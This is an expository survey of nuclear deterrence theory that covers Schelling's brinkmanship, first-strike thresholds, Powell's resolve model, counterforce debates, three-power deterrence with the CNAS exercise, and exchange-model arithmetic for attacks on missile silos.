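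A machine that is sure to fire may also fire by mistake. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compares this with a watchdog that is good at biting trespassers and so sometimes bites the postman. Let m be the chance that Southland's machine fires if Northland attacks, and let the chance of an accident be a tenth of m. Peace is worth 1 to Southland and nuclear war is worth −99. Southland then gains on average from building the machine only if m is below 10 percent. If m is 100 percent, the accident risk is 10 percent and Southland loses heavily on average.

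Leaders may also retaliate out of anger, without any machinery that commits them to it. Suppose Southland's leaders value punishing the attacker at v, and would fire if v is greater than c. Game theory does not count this as irrational, because it takes people's preferences as given. Before attacking, Northland would have to be more than 99 percent sure that the leaders of the country it devastated would not retaliate. The credibility problem is therefore probably less serious against an all-out first strike than the strict logic implies.

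Anger does much less to protect a border valley, because Southland's leaders would not give up their cities for it. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Southland takes part in something dangerous, such as a limited war, that might lead to a nuclear war even though neither side wants one. Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over by accident, so the other has a reason to row.

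Schelling worked out how large the risk should be. Let m now be the chance that Northland's advance ends in nuclear war. To deter Northland, m must exceed g/(g + L), the same 1 percent as before. But the threat may fail whatever Southland does, perhaps because Northland's leaders misread it or their generals do not obey. Let P be the chance of that failure, and let Y be what nuclear war costs Southland if keeping the valley is worth 1. The threat is worth making only if

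m < (1 − P) / (P × Y)

With P at 10 percent and Y at 99, the upper limit is about 9 percent. Any risk between 1 and 9 percent can protect the valley and still be worth taking, whereas a threat of certain war would be a terrible choice. Schelling described Western troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with a somewhat higher daily chance of setting off a general war. He pictured the "brink" of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery rather than a cliff edge, because a person at a cliff edge can still decide not to jump.

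The theory depends on leaders not fully controlling events. As Schelling noted, they could not just announce that the risk was 2 percent yesterday and is 7 percent today. They would have to do something that made war more likely. Nobody knows how to create a risk of exactly 3 percent, or whether the enemy will judge it to be 3 percent, zero or 30. Each improvement in safety devices and communications also weakens the threat a little, though few people would want fewer improvements.

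### Protecting an ally

Promises to defend other countries are the hardest to make credible. *Out of the Loop Again* notes that a nuclear strike on an ally's behalf would probably bring worse retaliation on the protector's own territory than conventional help would. Healey's remark about reassuring the Europeans referred to this problem.

Schelling's answer was to station troops where an invader must fight them, so that the protector is in the war from the first day and the war carries a risk of nuclear escalation. The protector faces that risk too. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) includes it in a model where a defender chooses how strong an army to keep, a challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then fights or gives way. Neither would start a nuclear war deliberately. A conventional war ends when one side wins or when an accident or blunder turns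 it nuclear.

Let p be the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, n the rate at which such a war turns nuclear, and α (alpha) a constant for how fast wars end by ordinary means. Schram assumes that lopsided wars end quickly and even ones drag on, so that wars end conventionally at the rate α/(p(1 − p)). The chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is then

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

With α at 1 and n at 0.04, a war has about a 1 percent chance of going nuclear when p, the defender's chance of winning, is 50 percent. The risk falls to about 0.4 percent when p is either 10 or 90 percent. Building up a weak army can therefore raise the risk that a war goes nuclear before further buildup lowers it.

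Nuclear risk can also reduce the number of troops a defender needs, because it frightens the challenger. But if the defender would rather give way than run that risk, it needs more troops before it will fight. Schram concludes that credibility remains a problem for extended deterrence, the use of threats to protect allies, and gives this as one reason Eisenhower found it hard to replace conventional forces in Europe with nuclear weapons.

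The model also predicts that nuclear powers will sometimes use heavy force to end a conflict quickly. Schram cites the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019. These cases are suggestive, but both governments had other reasons for wanting a quick result. The prediction also assumes that the danger comes mainly from how long a conflict lasts, but a rapid, deep attack might itself frighten the other side into using nuclear weapons. Schram leaves that possibility to later research.

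### Striking first out of fear

So far Northland has attacked to gain something. It might also attack because it thinks Southland is about to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this fear could lead two rational players into war. He pictured a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

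Let F be Northland's loss if it strikes first, S its larger loss if Southland strikes first, and e its estimate of the chance that Southland will strike. Waiting costs e × S on average, while striking costs F. Northland strikes if

e > F / S

This is a simplified form of the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) by Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, the US research organisation. If Northland would lose 80 by going first and 100 by going second, it strikes only when it is more than 80 percent sure that Southland will attack. If Northland then improves its counterforce weapons until a first strike would leave Southland with few missiles, F, its loss from going first, might fall to 20. The threshold would drop to 20 percent, so a much weaker suspicion of attack would lead Northland's leaders to start a war, even though they want one no more than before.

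Southland's calculation changes too. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American medium-range missiles in Europe with little protection. Soviet forces could have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have added very little to Soviet losses after a Soviet first strike, but they would have made an American first strike considerably more damaging. Both thresholds would have fallen, Moscow's because waiting had become more dangerous and Washington's because striking first had become more attractive. Submarines have nearly the opposite effect. They make a Soviet first strike almost as damaging to Moscow as an American one, so F comes close to S and even a government certain of an attack would gain almost nothing by striking first.

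Schelling's answer to his own question was reassuring. He gave both players the same payoffs: 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack together and −0.5 for the victim of a surprise. Each also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If both players know that this chance is 20 percent on each side, they both know that neither does better by attacking. If one side's chance rises above 50 percent, the other attacks in self-defence and both go to war. The model has no intermediate case in which the players' guesses about each other's fears build up into an attack. Either one side already has a good enough reason to attack without considering those guesses, or neither side attacks.

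The spiral does appear when players act out of fear. The householder's trembling can frighten the burglar, whose own trembling frightens the householder more, and each becomes more likely to shoot. Schelling also found that if one partner's distrust makes a deal unstable, the other may gain by paying for that partner's padlock. A nuclear power could likewise benefit from improving its enemy's warning system, or from visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack.

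A first-strike advantage does not necessarily make a crisis unstable. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, constructed games that are completely stable even though each side would do better to strike first than second. The formula F/S leaves out the option of giving way, which can often end the crisis. A frightened government may well prefer that to losing 20, let alone 80.

### False alarms and divided governments

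A government usually learns of an attack from a warning system, which can make two kinds of error. In Schelling's example, a crew may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft and start a war. On a fixed budget, adjusting the system to make one error rarer makes the other more common.

The estimate e therefore depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. Suppose Northland's system catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is about 0.1 percent. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 1,000, it rises to about 50 percent, because real attacks and false alarms are almost equally common. In that crisis, a government with a threshold of 0.8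 waits after an alarm, while one whose better counterforce weapons have lowered its threshold to 0.2 fires, even though about half of such alarms are false.

This is a particular worry for China, whose leaders would have to decide whether to launch missiles from their silos based on warnings from new satellites and radars that have never been used in a real crisis.

The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Ellsberg listed unauthorised acts by subordinates among the reasons deterrence might fail even when an attack makes no sense for the government as a whole. Schelling added that a rational group can behave like a nervous person. Suppose each member of a cabinet votes for war once the danger passes a personal limit, and attendance at the meeting is partly a matter of luck. The chance of a vote for war then rises with the fear of attack. As that chance rises on one side,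 the other sees more danger, so the spiral returns even though every voter is calm. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) examines a related problem, how an alliance's voting rules change its chance of retaliating.

Divided command can also strengthen deterrence, because an attacker cannot be sure that every submarine captain will stay passive. But the captains' independence also makes accidents more likely, and it adds less to deterrence once the threshold for retaliation is already as low as 1 percent.

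### Contests of risk

If neither side will deliberately start a nuclear war, a crisis becomes a test of who will put up with more danger. The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turned Schelling's idea into a formula for resolve, R, the largest risk of nuclear attack that a government would run in order to win. The formula has three other terms:

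- w is what winning is worth;
- s is the cost of submitting;
- d is the cost if events get out of control.

Running a risk r gives w × (1 − r) − d × r on average, and submitting gives −s. The government keeps going as long as the risk is the better of the two, so

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

R rises when the prize or the humiliation grows, and falls when war would do more damage. This is another form of the formula that weighs a first strike against a bad peace, with s in place of k and d in place of L.

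Colby remarks that contests of this kind favour the side that cares more, which follows from the formula if both sides would suffer about equally. Powell adds that if everyone knows which side has more resolve, there is no crisis, because the less determined side would only run risks and then give way. Crises happen when each side thinks it might be the more determined. Powell compares them to an auction in which both bidders pay the loser's bid, because the danger stops growing when one side quits. In one of his examples, each side believes there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A country whose own resolve is 10 percent ends up running a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding out longer would add more danger than it was worth.

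In the model, the danger is greatest when it is unclear which side has more resolve. Powell therefore doubts that the fairly calm second half of the Cold War is a good guide to crises with new nuclear powers. The early crises over Berlin and Cuba may be a better guide, because they happened before each side had learned how much the other cared. The United States and China have not learned in this way how much the other cares about Taiwan.

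*Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear weapons in crises, is more sceptical of nuclear coercion. It argues that coercion requires persuading a government that it will lose anyway or suffer unbearably, and that nuclear weapons are of limited use for conquest. This is consistent with Powell's formula but lowers expectations of what nuclear threats can achieve. A country defending what it already holds often has a larger s than the country trying to take it, and when both know this, nuclear threats will seldom dislodge the defender.

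### The price of counterforce

Powell's article is about missile defence, but counterforce lowers d in much the same way, and the numbers from the surprise-attack example illustrate the benefit. Northland loses 80 if it strikes first and 100 if it strikes second. It expects to strike first in three out of four wars, so its expected loss, d, is 85. If winning is worth 5 and submitting costs 4, Northland's resolve, R, is 9/90, or 10 percent. Southland cares more about the dispute and has a resolve of 15 percent, so Northland leaves it alone.

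When Northland's counterforce weapons reduce its loss from striking first to 20, the average loss d falls to 40 and R becomes 9/45, or 20 percent. Northland can now outlast Southland, which will probably give way if it understands the change. But the same weapons also cut the threshold for a first strike from 0.8 to 0.2.

Powell reached a similar result for missile defence. It would give the United States more freedom of action and make a small nuclear state more likely to back down, but both effects would be modest unless the defence was very good. Unless it was extremely good, it would also raise the chance of nuclear weapons hitting the United States, because a president with better protection would rationally push harder and run more risk, even without being overconfident.

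The model leaves out the fear of a first strike, which could make crises grow dangerous faster. Barry Nalebuff, whom Powell cites, showed in 1986 that in a similar game, faster-growing danger makes both sides quit sooner and leaves the total risk unchanged. That result depends on leaders seeing how quickly the danger is growing, and a leader who learns of it from a false alarm has no time to quit sooner.

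In *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, R. Harrison Wagner (1991) argues that counterforce can be rational. In his models, a government only needs to convince its enemy that there is some chance it would strike first as a last resort, even if it is not confident that it could disarm the enemy.

A small change to the surprise-attack formula shows how this could work. Suppose Northland is losing a conventional war, so that it loses k by waiting even if no nuclear attack comes. It strikes first when e exceeds (F − k)/(S − k). With k at 15, it would need to be 76 percent sure of an attack if F is 80, but only 6 percent sure if F is 20. Knowing this, Southland has a good reason not to push Northland that close to defeat. American strategists wanted this effect in Europe, where they feared losing to the Soviet army, and people who want damage limitation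 against China hope for something like it over Taiwan.

Southland could also respond by striking first, because it would fear a Northland willing to fire on a 6 percent suspicion. Wagner's argument shows that counterforce can be a rational choice for a government, but not that it makes the world safer. The benefit of counterforce also shrinks as Southland adds submarines and mobile missiles, because F climbs back towards S. Estimating how far F can really fall requires calculating the results of a first strike.

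### When the challenger would rather fight

Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour developed perfect deterrence theory, named after Selten's test, as a rival to the Schelling tradition. They allow only threats that a player would want to carry out. They also distinguish between a threat's capability and its credibility, which people tend to confuse. A threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than under the status quo, and credible if the threatener would prefer carrying it out to giving in.

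In a simple deterrence game, a Challenger can demand a change or leave things alone. If it makes a demand, the Defender concedes or resists. If the Defender resists, the Challenger backs down or fights. If war is the worst outcome for both, the Challenger would back down at the end, so the Defender can safely resist. The Challenger foresees this and makes no demand. Deterrence works even though neither side would fight.

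If the Challenger's preference changes so that it would rather fight than back down, it makes its demand. The Defender concedes because it still thinks war is the worst outcome. Its weapons and will have not changed. Zagare argues that earlier theorists paid too much attention to the Defender's threat and too little to how much the Challenger wants to overturn the status quo. Whether Beijing would prefer a major war to accepting the permanent loss of Taiwan may therefore matter more than the size of the American arsenal.

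Zagare concludes from this that once war is destructive enough to deter, adding more destruction does no further good, which supports minimum deterrence. He also concludes that protecting allies becomes harder as war gets more destructive, because the protector's promise to defend them becomes less believable. He recommends cooperating as long as the other side does, instead of committing to hard positions as Schelling advised.

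Zagare's contrast with classical deterrence theory is too sharp in places. He says supporters of the classical theory mostly favour an "overkill" arsenal and oppose minimum deterrence, but McNamara used assured destruction to stop the Air Force from getting thousands more missiles. Zagare's own theory is also less definite than its simple games suggest. When each side is unsure of the other's preferences, peace is always one possible equilibrium, and there are usually others in which deterrence fails. The theory shows that nuclear war between rational governments is possible, but not how likely it is. Its advantage is that it does not assume the answer to the credibility problem, and Zagare says statistical tests have supported it.

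### Room for smaller wars

The stability-instability paradox can be put in the same terms. Suppose Northland wants a province that belongs to Eastland, an ally of Southland. If Southland fights, Northland has a 70 percent chance of winning something worth 10, and the fighting costs it 2, so the war is worth 5 to it on average. Let q be the chance that the war turns nuclear, in which case Northland loses 990. It invades if

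5 × (1 − q) > 990 × q

which is true when q is below about 0.5 percent.

Secure submarines on both sides make q smaller, since neither government has to fear losing its weapons and neither gains much by firing them first. The paradox is that this safety can bring q below 0.5 percent and so make the invasion worthwhile. But Northland has to believe that it can fight another nuclear power for weeks or months with less than a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, and Schelling argued that leaders cannot be that sure. The paradox should therefore apply best to raids, border clashes and quick seizures of territory, and least to a long war between armies.

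In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) reaches a compatible result with a model in which a challenger chooses how much force to use. More force improves the challenger's chances but also raises the risk of escalation. The more likely it is that the defender has greater resolve, the less force the challenger uses. *Threading the Needle* (2025) asks when conventional success can coerce a nuclear rival. Its answer is that the coercing state needs a limited conventional option that achieves something without crossing the rival's thresholds for escalation, together with a strong nuclear force to discourage a nuclear reply. If that is right, China's new silos could make its conventional forces more useful over Taiwan, even if Beijing never mentions nuclear weapons.

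Keeping the nuclear balance uncertain, as some American strategists want to do with China, amounts to keeping q high. Schram's work suggests that this deters only up to a point, because Southland must also be willing to fight. Suppose that defending Eastland is worth 8 to Southland after the costs of the war, and that a nuclear war would cost it 990. Southland then fights only if q is below about 0.8 percent. When q is under 0.5 percent, Northland invades because war looks safe enough. When q is between 0.5 and 0.8 percent, Northland stays at home. Above 0.8 percent, Southland will not fight, and Northland can take Eastland without a war.

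## What changes when there are three nuclear powers

Most deterrence theory describes two players. Schelling could analyze how Moscow would respond to Washington without considering how Beijing would respond to either. China's build-up has made two-player models less useful, and American officials now speak of a "two-peer problem". They disagree about whether it threatens MAD itself or only makes other American aims harder to achieve.

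### The three-body argument

The best-known case that three nuclear powers are more dangerous than two is *The New Nuclear Age*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs article by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich. He expected a three-sided rivalry to make arms races more likely and to give governments stronger reasons to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Commentators have since compared this rivalry to the three-body problem in physics. *The Three Bomb Problem*, in the London Review of Books, explains that the paths of two masses pulling on each other are fairly easy to calculate, while three are unstable and chaotic. The comparison proves little, because some three-body systems last, as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon have for billions of years.

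Krepinevich's firmest point is that three countries cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined. Call the arsenals A, B and C. If A is at least B + C, and B is at least A + C, then adding the two conditions gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which is possible only if C is zero. Suppose each country starts with 1,000 warheads and tries to match the other two combined. The first builds up to 2,000, the second then needs 3,000, the third needs 5,000, and the first then needs 8,000.

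No country has to enter that race to keep a second-strike capability. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States did not need "to outnumber the combined total of our competitors" to deter them. Glaser, Acton and Fetter quote him with approval in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (2023).

Having three major nuclear powers makes arms control harder, because past treaties gave Washington and Moscow roughly equal limits. If all three countries accepted a limit of 1,500 warheads, the United States would face a combined 3,000. If it were allowed 3,000, Russia and China would each have to accept half the American number. Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution conclude that equal ceilings have no "stable resting point" among three powers, according to *No Nuclear Deal Can Satisfy U.S., Russia and China at Once*,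 a news report from the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya.

### Bystanders and opportunists

A third power can also gain while the other two fight. Suppose Northland, Southland and a new country, Westland, each have 1,000 warheads, 300 of them on single-warhead missiles in silos. Northland fires two warheads at each of Southland's silos and destroys 285. Northland now has 400 warheads, Southland has 715 and Westland still has 1,000. Using 600 warheads to destroy 285 would have made little sense even without Westland. Westland's advantage gives Northland another reason not to attack, but Westland also has less reason to help the other two settle their quarrel.

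Northland's planners may therefore want extra weapons in reserve. The Bulwark's *Is the United States Ready for the Next Nuclear Era?* applies this reasoning to the United States, which will probably need more deployed warheads than New START allowed if its force must absorb a first strike, retaliate and still deter the other rival. Northland has less reason to worry if it cares only about retaliation, since its remaining 400 warheads could still wreck Westland.

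In *Trump's Nuclear Review*, Edelman, Creedon and colleagues (2026), the former officials who want a "somewhat larger" force, fear that Russia and China might also act against the United States at the same time or "in collusive sequence". Opportunism would require less trust than collusion, since China could take advantage of American forces being busy in the Baltic to move against Taiwan without telling Moscow. In *Optimal Deterrence*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Acton (2025) calls the likelihood of either danger debatable, but notes that the next generation of American weapons will serve for four decades or more, too long for planners to ignore these dangers.

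If China or Russia took advantage of an American war with the other, it would mainly strain the US army and navy and American promises to allies. American submarines at sea could still retaliate against China after a war with Russia had begun.

### Why one side wants more warheads

A calculation with invented round numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose Russia and China each have 300 missile silos, and the United States would need two warheads per silo to attack them. A president thinks 100 warheads surviving a first strike would be enough to deter each rival, and half the deployed force would survive and work.

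| American aim | Against Russia alone | Against Russia and China | After China adds 200 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every silo | 600 warheads | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Retaliate with 100 warheads per rival | 200 deployed, so that 100 survive | 400 deployed | 400 deployed |

Adding China raises the counterforce requirement by 600 warheads and the retaliatory requirement by 200. Only the counterforce requirement grows as China builds more silos. A president who wanted 200 surviving warheads per rival would have to double the retaliatory requirement.

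The 400 figure already includes the reserve that concerns The Bulwark. If half of those warheads survived an attack, the United States could fire 100 at Russia and still have 100 to deter China. China would add little by joining the attack if Russia alone could already destroy the American silos and bomber bases. The surviving half would shrink mainly if the Russian and Chinese navies, searching together, found submarines that one navy would miss.

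Glaser, Acton and Fetter therefore think the existing US force can deter both Russia and China. Acton says it could do unacceptable damage to "any adversary or combination of adversaries", provided the United States modernises it sensibly. He would stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and national leaders, and aim only at conventional forces and the industries that support them. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might first target Chinese ships approaching the island, to frighten Beijing into stopping. He says this needs far fewer weapons than trying to destroy an army.

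Franklin Miller, a longtime architect of American nuclear strategy and one of Edelman's co-authors, wants a force that can threaten Russian and Chinese assets, including nuclear forces, "separately and in combination". In *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024), Greg Weaver concludes that the United States may need more deployed warheads than New START's 1,550. If destroying enemy missiles is a requirement, these writers are right that China's silos call for a larger force. Acton accepts their arithmetic but rejects the requirement, because he thinks mobile missiles, launch on warning and further Chinese building would leave the United States vulnerable to devastation whatever it spent.

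A president might also take a position between these two, threatening 500 army bases, command bunkers and arms factories in each country with one warhead apiece, but no silos. That would require 1,000 surviving warheads, so at the same survival rate the United States would have to deploy 2,000. Someone can therefore want more than 1,550 warheads without believing in damage limitation, but damage limitation is what makes the requirement open-ended.

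The rule against deliberately targeting civilians also increases the number of weapons needed. An Atlantic Council brief, *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, argues that a "counterforce-only" approach would lead to large requirements and probably a three-party arms race. Some writers would return to threatening cities, but *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for Tripolar Deterrence* (Payne, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) opposes this. Acton's target list avoids deliberate attacks on the population, though he expects that a full-scale attack on those targets would still destroy the enemy as a functioning state and leave hundreds of millions dead or dying. His proposal therefore keeps assured destruction while changing the official targets.

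### How two rivals would read a larger American force

The United States might build 1,200 counterforce warheads so that it could attack both rivals at once. China would notice that the United States could also aim all 1,200 at China's 300 silos, or four at each. If two warheads have a 95 percent chance of destroying a silo, about 15 silos would survive an attack by 600 warheads. With four warheads per silo, fewer than one would survive on average, assuming that one pair's failure does not make the other's more likely. Russia could make the same calculation. Acton expects both countries to conclude that the United States wants superiority over each of them, and to build more weapons.

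Acton may overstate how much Russian and Chinese decisions depend on Washington's. In the CSIS report *Risks of Racing*, Tiedens (2026) finds that the two countries' threat perception is "relatively inelastic" because of domestic factors and long-standing distrust. If so, an American build-up might provoke them less than critics fear, and American restraint might reassure them less than Acton hopes. Acton himself expects Moscow and Beijing to doubt at first that the United States had given up counterforce.

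Neither side thinks the United States is well placed for an arms race. Acton estimates that it could add about 1,000 deployed warheads in the short term. Further large increases would probably have to wait until the early 2040s, while factories replace decades-old missiles and submarines. Ford (2026), in *Integrating Strategy and Capability Development for Deterrence in the New Security Environment*, favours more theatre nuclear weapons but agrees that production is close to its limit. He worries that these limits tempt rivals to think they could win a race, while Acton sees them as a reason not to start one.

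### Models with three players

In a report for US Strategic Command, the research company NSI (2021) described theory on deterring two or more peers as "still emerging", and there is still little of it. The most developed model is in Zagare's *Double deterrence* (2023), which extends perfect deterrence theory to one Defender and two Challengers, who might be the United States, China and Russia.

He thinks older theory can handle two situations. If the Challengers have separate quarrels with the Defender, whatever deters the harder one will also deter the easier one, provided the two crises do not come at once. If they act as a single bloc, the Defender in effect has one opponent. His model covers the case where Challenger 2 acts only after Challenger 1 has upset the status quo:

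1. Challenger 1 makes a demand or leaves things alone.
2. The Defender gives way or resists.
3. If the Defender gives way, Challenger 2 can make a demand of its own, which the Defender can accept or fight.
4. If the Defender resists, Challenger 1 backs down or fights. If it fights, Challenger 2 joins in or stays out.

Zagare varies the players' preferences to get 36 cases. When all the players know one another's preferences, deterrence holds in 26 of them, but nobody knows how common each case is, so this doesn't show how often deterrence would succeed. It always holds if the Defender would rather fight than give way, or if Challenger 1 would back down when resisted. Challenger 2's preferences change the result in only four cases, where Challenger 1 will fight only if it has help and the Defender would give way if Challenger 1 were ready to fight. Zagare concludes that the Defender should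 concentrate on whichever opponent would move first, even if that is the weaker one.

The conclusion depends on an assumption, which Zagare states in a footnote, that a Defender willing to fight Challenger 1 is also willing to fight both Challengers at once. But the United States might well fight China alone and give way if Russia were certain to join. Suppose the Defender has those preferences, and Challenger 1 will fight if resisted but prefers peace to war. The outcome then depends on Challenger 2, whom Zagare treats as a minor concern. If Challenger 2 will stay out, the Defender would resist, so Challenger 1 makes no demand. If Challenger 2 will join in, the Defender would give way, so Challenger 1 makes its demand.

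Critics of planning for one war at a time make a similar complaint. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, says planners must judge American forces against simultaneous demands. Zagare's model, adjusted in this way, gives these critics some support, but it points to a problem of credibility and conventional strength more than of warhead numbers.

When the players are unsure of one another, Challenger 2 matters most if the Defender's and Challenger 1's threats are both moderately credible. In *Two Against One*, the published version, Zagare (2024) therefore expects a danger zone just before and after a rising Challenger 1 reaches parity with the Defender. That would be worrying for the United States and China, but the model contains only preferences and beliefs, so Zagare has to assume that credibility follows the balance of forces. He warns that other assumptions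 could give other results.

Game theorists also study which groupings of players can last. They call an arrangement part of the "core" if no group could do better by breaking away from it. Suppose three players are dividing 100 coins and any two can impose a split. If they share equally, two of them can take 50 each instead. The player left out can then offer one of those two 60 and keep 40. Some pair can always overturn a division in this way, so the core is empty.

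*Asymmetric Core*, a study that builds partly on Zagare's work, applies this idea to three peer powers plus regional nuclear states. It concludes that the regional states empty the core and make simultaneous global stability "mathematically impossible". An empty core means that some group of states could always gain by rearranging its alliances, which is much less serious than nuclear war. The result also depends on the value the model assigns to each coalition, and nobody can measure what a Russian-Chinese coalition is worth to its members.

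*Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (2026) models escalation as a relative of Nim, the game in which players take turns removing counters from piles. The sizes of the permitted steps determine who ends up having to act, and each theatre of war can be a separate pile. This helps in analysing a war fought in two places, but such games normally have only two players, and the result does not depend on how much anyone cares about Taiwan or Estonia.

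### The CNAS scenarios

Scenarios can include details these models leave out. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studied the two-peer problem for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2025 and 2026, and published the results in October 2026 as *Charting the New Nuclear Age*. According to Vladimir Ovchinsky's summary in the Russian newspaper Zavtra, the researchers built a framework for writing scenarios, then used one fictional conflict for a tabletop exercise in which experts played the governments.

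The players running Russia and China acted independently, each exploiting the situation it found, but together they strained American forces. They gradually widened blockades and joined in escalating hostilities, while avoiding open aggression and staying below the threshold of a direct clash with the United States. The American players struggled to reverse these gains without making the conflict worse.

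Nuclear signals did not help the American side much. Strategic bombers were the only visible and usable American nuclear force in the Pacific, and commanders also needed them for conventional strikes. The American side prepared nuclear delivery systems without a direct message from its leaders explaining why, and its opponents judged the signals too weak to change their plans. CNAS recommends that the United States consider nuclear weapons it could visibly deploy in the region, including land-based missiles, as well as more stealth bombers and tankers.

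The researchers also advise the Pentagon not to plan only for two large, simultaneous wars closely coordinated by Russia and China. They think aggression by one country and then the other is more likely, because it does not require Moscow and Beijing to trust each other.

The CNAS players found a plausible way for two rivals to overstretch the United States without an agreement, which is useful to planners who had assumed that collusion was the main danger. But one exercise cannot show how likely that outcome is. Different experts might have played Xi more boldly, and the players did not face the real risk of losing a city. The judgment that sequential aggression is more likely rests on a sensible argument about trust, not on results from many games.

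The exercise also strained bombers, tankers and transport between theatres, but not the ability to retaliate. CNAS expects that when all sides have nuclear weapons, governments will have strong incentives to control escalation, which will make conflicts longer. The Russian and Chinese players were cautious about a direct clash, which fits that expectation, and made steady gains below the threshold, which fits the stability-instability paradox.

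## Could a first strike succeed? The calculations

The CNAS players never had to find out whether retaliation would work, and no government can find out in peacetime. Analysts estimate it with exchange models, which simulate an attack on one side's nuclear forces and calculate what would survive. Officials run these models with secret data on accuracy and reliability, while scholars rely on published estimates. People rarely dispute the arithmetic, but they disagree about what the attacked country would be doing when the warheads arrived and how many surviving weapons an attacker could tolerate.

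### How an exchange model works

Suppose Southland has 300 missile silos this time, and Northland attacks them. Some of Northland's missiles will fail at launch or in flight, so say that 80 percent of its warheads arrive. Each arriving warhead has a 94 percent chance of destroying its silo, a figure that depends on its explosive power, the strength of the silo and, above all, how close it lands. The chance that one warhead succeeds is

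0.80 × 0.94 ≈ 0.75

A silo survives two warheads only if both fail, which happens about 0.25 × 0.25, or 6 percent, of the time. With N silos, n warheads aimed at each one and a success rate of p, the average number of surviving silos is

N × (1 − p)^n

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silos surviving on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | about 75 | practically zero |
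| 2 | 600 | 18 or 19 | less than 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 900 | about 5 | about 1 percent |
| 4 | 1,200 | about 1 | nearly a third |

The first 300 warheads destroy about 225 silos, and the last 300 destroy three or four. An attack expected to destroy 94 percent of its targets is excellent by ordinary military standards, but it gives Northland practically no chance of destroying every missile.

Northland can do better if it sees which of its missiles fail and fires replacements. If it could replace every warhead that failed to arrive, the success rate would rise to 94 percent, and two warheads per silo would leave only about one surviving silo. Some failures would come too late for anyone to notice, so the number of surviving silos would be between one and 18.

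The formula also assumes that warheads fail independently of one another. If they do, luck alone would rarely move the number of surviving silos outside a range of about 10 to 27. But a hidden fault in the whole missile type might cut the share of warheads that arrive from 80 percent to 50 percent, and then about 84 silos would survive. An attacker's main risk is misjudging the reliability of its own weapons, which it has never used in a war.

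Silos are also easier targets than missile trucks and submarines. Suppose Southland has 100 missile trucks and eight submarines that each carry 16 single-warhead missiles. Northland destroys every truck in a garrison and every submarine in port, but cannot find the rest.

- On an ordinary day, 10 trucks and one submarine are out. Southland keeps 18 silo missiles, 10 on trucks and 16 at sea, or 44 in all.
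- In a crisis, 80 trucks and six submarines are out. Southland keeps 18 + 80 + 96, or 194.
- If Southland launches on warning, Northland's warheads fall on empty silos, and up to 300 silo missiles are already on their way.

Southland's behaviour therefore affects the result far more than a change of a few points in accuracy does. The surviving missiles must still receive a launch order and get through any defences, so 44 is an upper limit on retaliation on an ordinary day.

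### The 2006 calculation

Lieber and Press (2006) ran a model of this kind in *The End of MAD?*, the scholarly version of their *Foreign Affairs* article. They concluded that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike.

Lieber and Press concentrated on Russia as the hardest case. *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), a set of letters from critics with a reply from Lieber and Press, describes the scenario. The United States secretly brings its forces to full readiness and attacks on an ordinary day, when Russia's submarines are in port, its mobile missiles are in their garrisons and its bombers are parked on a few runways. It fires 2,890 warheads at 799 targets, or between three and four per target. Lieber and Press assumed that Russia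 could not launch before the first warheads landed, because its early warning system would probably not give its leaders enough time.

They varied the accuracy and reliability of the American weapons to see whether the result depended on optimistic figures. They thought a surprise attack on Russian forces in their peacetime state had "a reasonable chance of success", but that a strike would probably fail if those forces were on alert.

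Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, point out that they used the same kind of model with which Cold War analysts had shown a disarming strike to be impossible. Their result differed because missiles had become much more accurate and arsenals much smaller. They add that what they had since learned from officials and officers suggested they had understated American capabilities.

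### What the critics disputed

Russian analysts disputed the inputs to these calculations. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a post on a blog about Russian nuclear forces, called the argument convincing at first look but disputed its account of Russia's bombers. Safranchuk (2006), an analyst in Moscow, reported the view that the Americans had exaggerated the poor state of Russia's arsenal and warning system. Leonid Ivashov, a conservative retired general, dismissed the idea of American primacy.

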